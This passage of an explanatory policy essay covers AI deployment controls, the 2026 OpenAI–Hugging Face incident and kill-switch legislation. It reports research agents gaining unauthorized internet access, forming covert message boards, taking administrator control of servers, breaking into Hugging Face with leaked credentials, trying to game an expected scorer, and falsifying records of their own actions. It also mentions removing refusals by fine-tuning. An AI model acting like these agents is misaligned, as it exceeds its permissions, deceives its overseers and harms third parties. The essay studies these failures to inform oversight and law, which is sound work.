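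If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique was a poor reason for a shutdown of nearly three weeks. Still, the episode shows that a company can withdraw a very capable model from all its users on the day a government demands it, as long as the model runs only on computers the company controls. Anthropic has kept the two-name arrangement since. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that is again identical underneath to its Fable counterpart but available only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

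*Beware delaying public deployment* points out that such a delay can do harm unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the company can use the withheld model to build the next one while outsiders judge the state of AI by products one or two generations old. For Mythos, this risk has to be weighed against the months defenders gained to repair their software.

### Four days in the life of GPT-4o

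OpenAI's GPT-4o had been on the market for almost a year when an update made ChatGPT overly flattering. The company began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. In one widely shared conversation, ChatGPT described a plan to sell dung on a stick as genius. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

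In a May 2 post, "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy", OpenAI explained how this had happened. It had combined several changes that each looked useful, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to like agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check.

Before release, the update scored well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the evaluation and trial results. Giving a model to a few people first helps find faults they dislike, but it is a poor way to find faults they enjoy. This trial was very unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it measured much the same user approval that had caused it.

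OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with personality, honesty or reliability block a launch even when the scores looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try updates early, and promised to announce small changes as well as large ones. Restoring the earlier weights removed the fault within a day, but people had already received advice from the faulty version, and some may have acted on it.

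### Weights that anyone can download

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, and Anthropic could suspend Fable, because nobody else had the weights. A person who downloads a model's weights can run it on rented or private chips without any classifiers. The developer can't see what they do with it, suspend their access or make them accept an update. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who had Fable's weights would in effect have Mythos.

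Refusals trained into a model's weights offer only slightly more protection than a separate program. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish further trained Meta's Llama 2 chat models, whose weights were public, and removed most of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used a single GPU and spent less than 200 dollars.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. During those 12 days, Moonshot could have changed the model or withdrawn it. Afterwards, it could only publish a better version and hope that people switched. A developer that plans to publish weights can leave dangerous material out of the training data, since teaching a model knowledge it never had is harder than removing its refusals.

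Publishing weights also has benefits that a company can't offer in any other way. Researchers can study the model, and no company or government can take it away from people who rely on it. OpenAI said it published the full GPT-2 partly to help others detect text the model generated. Because publication can't be undone, there is reason to test more beforehand, both the model itself and what others could turn it into. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk level.

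A developer can also take an irreversible step by accident or without publishing any weights. It can't retrieve weights that a thief has copied. Gokaslan and Cohen could rebuild GPT-2 because OpenAI had described how it worked, and nobody can withdraw a description once people have read it. After Mythos Preview posted its escape method online, Anthropic could try to have the pages removed, but someone might already have saved them.

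### What makes a company test

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary framework that sets out when to assess a model for severe risks. In the first versions, the main trigger for an assessment was growth in effective compute (computing power plus better algorithms).

| Company | Triggers in the first version | Triggers in a recent version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: each fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | 2026: a risk report every three to six months, and the release of a significantly more capable model |
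| OpenAI | 2023: each twofold increase in effective compute | 2025: the planned release of a frontier model, or an internal agent that is a substantial advance |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: each sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning | 2025: regular tests, plus a safety review before launch if the model has reached a set capability level |

The old rules differed a good deal in how often they required testing. For a 64-fold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's rule would have required six rounds of testing, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. But all three applied during training, whether or not the company intended to release the model. The companies probably dropped them partly because so much progress now comes from post-training and the tools around a model, which measures of compute capture poorly.

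The newer triggers depend mostly on dates, releases and capabilities, and each leaves a gap. Anthropic's regular reports can miss developments between them. The most capable model in its first risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published its assessment of the much stronger Mythos Preview only on April 7, after six weeks of internal use. Its framework requires such an update when it releases a model, so a model kept inside the company may not be covered until the next regular report.

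OpenAI's framework covers some of these cases, because it can require an assessment for an agent used only inside the company or for the publication of a model's weights. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. The rule for Critical models became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company's upcoming Astra model might have reached that level in hacking. Google DeepMind likewise extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

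None of these triggers would have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o, which was no more capable than the version before it. The frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons and leave ordinary behavioral faults to each company's release tests. The law also leaves a gap before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system to outsiders.

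One remedy is to assess the company instead of the model. In a November progress report, METR (2025) planned to regularly assess the risk that each developer as a whole could lose control of its systems, based on its most advanced models and information the company supplies. Anthropic's dated reports already work somewhat like this. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the August 2026 report, which covers a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic intends to use that model only internally, so a test scheduled for its release would never take place.

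## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21, and July 22 became known as "Skynet Day". Kellman and Bahr explained the name in an Associated Press article and added that the Skynet of the films is not imminent.

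News of the incident spread on July 22, and Nusca (2026) covered it in a *Fortune* newsletter early that morning. OpenAI's chronology has no entry for that date. Hugging Face had locked the agents out nine days earlier, and OpenAI had already stopped the test. Even so, July 22 has begun to replace the real dates. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, places both the escape and the break-in on that day.

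The main narrative in OpenAI's technical report of August 26 begins on May 8, 74 days before the disclosure. The report also lists, without explanation, a file that agents wrote to an internal server on April 20, which would move the start to 92 days before the disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people knew and decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 8, 12 and 13 | Agents in training try to get around missing internet access and leave each other notes | OpenAI doesn't mention anyone noticing at the time |
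| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees it; OpenAI doesn't report what the team did |
| June 27 | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace this to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 4 to 6 | The agents' activity crashes a shared server | Responders find that agents control the server, then rebuild it and block the known route |
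| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI approves the restart |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't know; Hugging Face shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detects unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| July 21 | The public learns who was responsible | OpenAI publishes its first account |

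### Notes about a missing file

The incident began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files from Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so the task was impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended that. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked Artifactory, one of the few tools it could reach. Artifactory is a server that supplies software packages so that agents don't have to download them from the internet. The attack failed, but it left a file on the server.

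Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note on the same server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On May 13 another agent, which did have limited internet access, looked for the same file on Hugging Face with a login token that somebody had left exposed online. Other agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

By mid-May, agents had tried most of the methods they would combine in July: attacking Artifactory, asking each other for help and using other people's credentials on Hugging Face. Each act was minor, and OpenAI later had to search millions of agent runs to reconstruct the pattern. It would be unfair to expect anyone to have understood the first note, but the team that saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May was in a better position. It could have asked for the runs to stop or made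 sure that the security staff knew.

### The decision to let the test continue

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. ExploitGym is a test in which a model must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. Responders traced the next day's alert to the right test and noticed that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop.

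This was an oversight point, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The people involved had found the source of the activity and could have ended it. OpenAI doesn't say why they didn't. They may have found the alert less alarming because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking.

The outage on July 4 forced OpenAI to look again. Responders found an account that the agents had created for themselves, took the server offline and canceled the agents' credentials. Rebuilding Artifactory also happened to erase the message board. Although two groups of employees had seen the board by then, the leaders of the response didn't understand its significance. They closed the route the agents had used to gain control, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a reason to look for another. Agents were back on the public internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

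### From a request for help to a break-in

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Late on July 8, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this new message board. They soon found a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

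The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check. Over the following days, the agents tried to trick the scorer they expected, and many of them hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of this improved their scores.

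On July 10 an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them. At 4:38 a.m. UTC on July 11, the same agent extracted private data from a Hugging Face server, and by late afternoon agents were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from having access to one part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They took passwords, some private data and four private collections of code.

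OpenAI didn't know this was happening. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer. It discovered its own role only because the agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's internal systems, which set off the alert of July 19. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have made the connection eventually.

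After the alert, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traces much of this behavior to reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on the result, an agent can earn it by cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received the reward. Another agent had to set a specific time for a post on a mock social media site, which didn't let users do that. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time from there and was also rewarded.

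When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. Unauthorized messages between agents remained about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents were generalizing from exercises that taught them to work together. It had also trained the model to be persistent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

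The programmer Simon Willison had suspected something similar. OpenAI revealed at a security conference in August that a training run for an unreleased model had begun on May 7, and Willison (2026) argued that this was probably the key to what went wrong. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's evidence is a correlation within a training run. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a similar model trained without the faulty rewards.

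OpenAI trained the main model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. If the explanation is right, the delay in repairing them after May 26 gave the model a chance to learn from using them.

OpenAI (2026) first described the main model as "pre-release" and clarified a week later that it was an internal research prototype. Only a few employees used it, and it would never have had a release review. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, but the version they used lacked some of the public version's safeguards.

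OpenAI had removed those safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It runs such tests to decide how much protection a model needs before release. This safety test gave the agents both a motive and an opportunity to break out. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it hadn't applied them to these tests.

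### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior, and three investigators spent six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

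Wijk and colleagues corrected OpenAI's first account, which had described the models as looking for test solutions. They used AI software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking a solution or records of other attempts. Agents could fall into several categories, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

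Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway. Some declined. One hesitated to run unauthorized code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as permission. A few accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Unlike the single machine with a single plan in the *Terminator* films, these were many agents that sometimes got in each other's way.

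About 7 percent of the agents the investigators examined had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The examples were small and obvious tests. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But a human investigator would rely on the same records, so the technique could also hide a future attack from people.

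Wijk and colleagues did not judge OpenAI's response. Their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and the events during training in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the main model. To get through the material in time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing.

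The detailed evidence about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. Its two publications of August 26 differ slightly on how serious the warnings were. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, and in the shorter account that they "should have".

### Nine weeks of warnings and a fast attack

The incident supports the process account in most respects. Sixty-four days passed between the first attack on Artifactory and the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents' methods developed in steps, and OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to intervene, in late May, on June 27 and after the outage. It would have been enough to ask why supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other and to keep the tests off until they had an answer, even if no one had predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

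The final stage was much more abrupt. Wijk and colleagues found that about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and that the share rose to more than 90 percent within hours. Each agent could use another's discovery almost immediately, so their collective abilities jumped even if no individual model had improved. A weekly safety review could have missed the whole attack, whereas Skynet's operators had 25 days.

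OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which would have left enough time to stop the test, even at the agents' speed. The company made this estimate after studying what the agents had done, so the system might perform worse against an unfamiliar kind of attack. Detection also doesn't help if the people who receive the warning decide to carry on, as they did after the alert of June 27.

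The decision to resume testing on July 7 is the nearest thing to a switch in this story. It put tens of thousands of agents to work at once on tasks that many couldn't solve, next to a server with flaws that nobody had found yet. But it didn't create the agents' abilities or their habit of working around restrictions.

OpenAI shut the model family down in stages. By July 23, the day lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, it had reported that the main model's family was shut down and its weights were locked away. It stopped all remaining training and use of the model on July 25, and found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family on July 29. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Because the company regained control, the incident does not meet the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

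### The pause and the other laboratories

OpenAI then slowed its own research, partly because of the incident and partly because it was worried about the hacking abilities of its Astra model. On August 18, it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26.

The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If the monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they are still unsure after that, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas on June 27 the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a company in a hurry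 will have an incentive to cut back on it.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that laboratories need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. According to the article, nothing guarantees they will. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone can prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

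Other companies had comparable failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so they didn't have to break out first as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic still judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

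According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem, and Anthropic has built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data.

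## The AI Kill Switch Act and when AI laws start to apply

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Despite its name, the bill also provides for measures milder than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down. Like any law on AI, it has to define the events that trigger it, and the Hugging Face breach is a good test of whether it picks the right ones.

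### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, even if the company didn't train the model itself.

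Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as disabling one ability or moving whatever depends on the system to an earlier version. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would write the detailed rules. The department could revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year without another vote in Congress.

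The bill counts four things as a "covered incident":

- Somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

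All four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, because it includes cases in which people could easily regain control. A programming assistant that, to finish a job, removed a safety check without permission might qualify. The broad definition would let the government act before anyone is hurt, but it could also overwhelm the department with reports of minor faults.

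| Event | What follows |
|---|---|
| The bill becomes law | DHS issues rules within 90 days and voluntary shutdown standards within 180 |
| A company learns of an incident | It reports to DHS within 15 days |
| DHS determines that an incident has occurred | After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, it may order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown |
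| The company receives the order | It complies, preserves the model's weights and records, and notifies users as soon as practicable |
| The company objects within 48 hours | The order stays in force, and if DHS doesn't answer within five days, the objection fails |
| The company goes to court | It must do so within 60 days of the order |

The company has to preserve the weights, so a shutdown under the bill is meant to be reversible. A company that breaks the rules could pay up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order. At $20 million a day, a company with the minimum annual revenue of $500 million would owe a year's revenue in 25 days.

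However, a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown mechanism could therefore fail when somebody needed it, and the company might pay no penalty. The bill doesn't explicitly require companies to practice a shutdown, which is how they would find such a defect before an emergency.

The bill is not yet law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. The bill tracker PolicyRisk (2026) lists 11 cosponsors as of October 5, including two Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

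*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley each had a rival bill in the Senate, and that none had a date for a vote. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation.

### A breach that began in a test

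Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill might not cover the breach its sponsors cite. The bill deals with incidents outside testing and with systems offered to third parties, but the breach began inside a structured test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing" from its definitions of an incident and a loss-of-control scenario. A lawyer could argue that the agents stopped taking part in red-teaming once they reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't require "other structured testing" to happen in a controlled environment, and OpenAI was still running its hacking test when the agents attacked Hugging Face. On the most natural reading, the exemption covers the whole attack.

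It is less clear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Offering a system to third parties is part of the bill's definition of a company, not of a system. OpenAI sells access to other expensive models, so it would be a covered company anyway, and its duty to keep a shutdown capability could then extend to an unreleased prototype that cost enough to develop. The bill could also be read as covering only the systems a company sells. DHS could settle this in its rules, but it would have much more trouble removing the exemption for testing, which Congress would have written into the definition of an incident.

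The sponsors haven't explained the exemption. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), they write that the bill addresses the problems behind the OpenAI breach and any future case in which a "deployed" model goes rogue. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Lieu told reporters the bill was for a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". That description fits the agents at Hugging Face better than the bill's text does.

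*Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) dates the posted draft to July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so whoever wrote the exemption can't have had this breach in mind. The sponsors had two days between OpenAI's disclosure and the bill's introduction to change the exemption, but they left it in.

Some exemption for testing makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, as Anthropic's did when they tried to get Mythos Preview to steal its own weights. If companies had to report every successful attempt to the government, and each report could lead to a shutdown order, they would have a reason to test less. A narrower exemption could cover only behavior that testers set out to provoke and whose effects stay inside the test environment. Under that exemption, the attack on Hugging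 Face would count as an incident.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The best argument for a shutdown power is that the US government has already used one without a law designed for it. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent framework governs when or by what standard the government should use such power. H.R. 9917 would at least name the official in charge, list the grounds for an order and give the company a way to appeal.

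But the bill might not cover the June case either, though its sponsors also cite it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government worried that people might misuse the model. Most of the bill's incidents concern a model acting against people's intentions, but Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or pursued a goal of its own. No deaths or large losses followed.

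Supporters also argue that no law guarantees companies can stop their own systems. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters favored a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result doesn't show whether they would want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it.

Critics have focused on that question. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2026) and co-author Lisa Klaassen warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is clearest on who decides. The Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement. The Secretary also has wide discretion over what to shut off, provided the order is proportionate.

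The bill is vaguest about evidence. It requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has occurred but sets no standard of proof. The department could subpoena documents and witnesses, but in the first days it would probably depend on the company's own report, which may arrive 15 days after the company learns of the incident. By comparison, the agents took over several groups of Hugging Face's machines in less than 13 hours.

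The bill allows an emergency order only after an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but a credible risk is enough only for the gradual measures that companies might have to prepare. People who expect a slow takeoff can regard the incident as one warning among many. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that, with a strong enough AI, there might be no chance to respond after the first serious incident.

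*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, attributes the bill to science fiction. The article opens with a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and locks its controllers out of their servers. The bill's name encourages the comparison, but its text has a more obvious source in the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June, a month before the draft. The text also includes measures too undramatic for a film, such as slowing a model down.

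A shutdown capability would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI could already stop its tests. On June 27, its staff let one continue despite an alarm. A law would have helped only if it had required them to stop the test or to alert someone outside the company who would have wanted it stopped.

### What a shutdown would shut down

A widely used model runs as copies on many computers, so it isn't confined to any one machine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is "no actual red button". Companies can turn off individual servers, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

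A shutdown can also be too broad. Only about 35 of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using. An order to shut Sol down would have cut off OpenAI's customers to stop a few agents that the company could have stopped by ending one test.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a Georgetown University guide for policymakers, describes several levels at which people could intervene, from chips and data centers to networks and software. At each level the action can be narrow or broad. An engineer might disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and a network operator might block one address or many. Whoever controls the switch may not work for the company that made the model. Before giving an order, an official therefore has to know the source of the problem, the least disruptive way to stop it, and who can do so.

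Stopping an agent that has left its developer's computers would be harder. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, treat cutting the electricity as the last resort and conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. Backup power might keep a data center running anyway. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it, so a copy could run in many more places. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for specifying who should decide to stop a system but not how to stop it.

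The technical actions listed in H.R. 9917 are all ones a company takes on systems it can access, so they don't affect copies that other people run from published weights. The bill directs DHS to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, but to stop those copies, officials would have to find the people running them and deal with them one at a time.

### Training, internal use, release and incidents

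California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on large AI models. The bill required developers to be able to perform a "full shutdown", but only of models and copies they controlled. It also applied earlier in a model's development than any other law discussed here, because a developer needed the shutdown capability, written safety procedures and protection against theft before it began to train a covered model. The shutdown had to be able to stop training too.

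Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by whether people used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. On the same day, the California Governor's Office (2024) announced that he had signed another bill requiring the state's emergency services office to do more to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure.

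A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It does not require a kill switch. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These larger developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it.

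Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to bring out that behavior. This exemption is narrower than the one in H.R. 9917 because it doesn't cover behavior that testers were not looking for.

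The EU's AI Act has several triggers. If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. Most other duties depend on placing the model on the market, and the Act excludes models used only for research before then. Once a model is covered, the duties continue throughout its life. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

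Two more state laws take effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), New York will require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Because the audits are due every year, a company can't avoid them by keeping a model unreleased.

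A federal law could override some of these. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed a version that would let more protective state laws stand. Lieu would accept federal rules only as a minimum that states can exceed.

The incidents of 2026 have also revived part of SB 1047. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, refers to AI agents working together to defeat companies' security. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that Newsom was reviving a kill switch he had vetoed two years before. The order asks experts to consider a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), but doesn't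 require one yet.

### The triggers applied to Hugging Face

OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on July 20. If its deadlines ran from that day, the laws and bills would have applied as follows:

| Trigger | Law or bill | Result | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | SB 1047 (vetoed) | A shutdown capability before the main model's training began | Clear, if the model was large enough |
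| Start of training | SB 53 | OpenAI already needed a published framework | Clear |
| Training compute | EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | A reading, because the Act excludes research models |
| Internal use | SB 53 | Risks from the prototype belong in the framework and the regular summaries | A reading, because training and testing may not count as use |
| Release | EU AI Act, SB 53 | No release duties for the main model | Clear, because OpenAI never released it |
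| Incident | EU code of practice | Report by July 25 | A reading, because the main model was never on the market |
| Incident | SB 53 | Report by August 4 | A reading, because the breach may not meet the definition |
| Incident | RAISE Act | Report by July 23 | Clear that the law was not yet in force |
| Incident | H.R. 9917 | Report by August 4 | Probably exempt as testing, and not yet law |

None of the duties triggered by a model's release applied to the main model. The duties attached to GPT-5.6 Sol's release had already applied, but the version OpenAI used in the test lacked some of the public version's safeguards. SB 53's rule on internal use comes closest to addressing the actual danger. Whether it applied depends on whether running tens of thousands of agents in a test counts as internal use, or whether only the work of the few employees who used the prototype does. The rule's purpose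 favors counting the test, since a model can evade oversight just as well during a test.

The incident triggers depend on what the company knows. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, but a deadline that runs from discovery might not have started until July 20. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time. The alarm of June 27 probably would not have met any of the legal definitions of an incident, because the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI. If it had, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30, eleven days before the break-in, and a 15-day deadline on July 12, during the attack.

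Reports also need supporting evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, observes that state laws require companies to report incidents but not to investigate them in any particular way or keep particular records. H.R. 9917 would make a company preserve weights and records, but only after an emergency order. OpenAI erased the agents' message board when it rebuilt a server in early July, long before anyone could have issued such an order.

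### Why laws need dates

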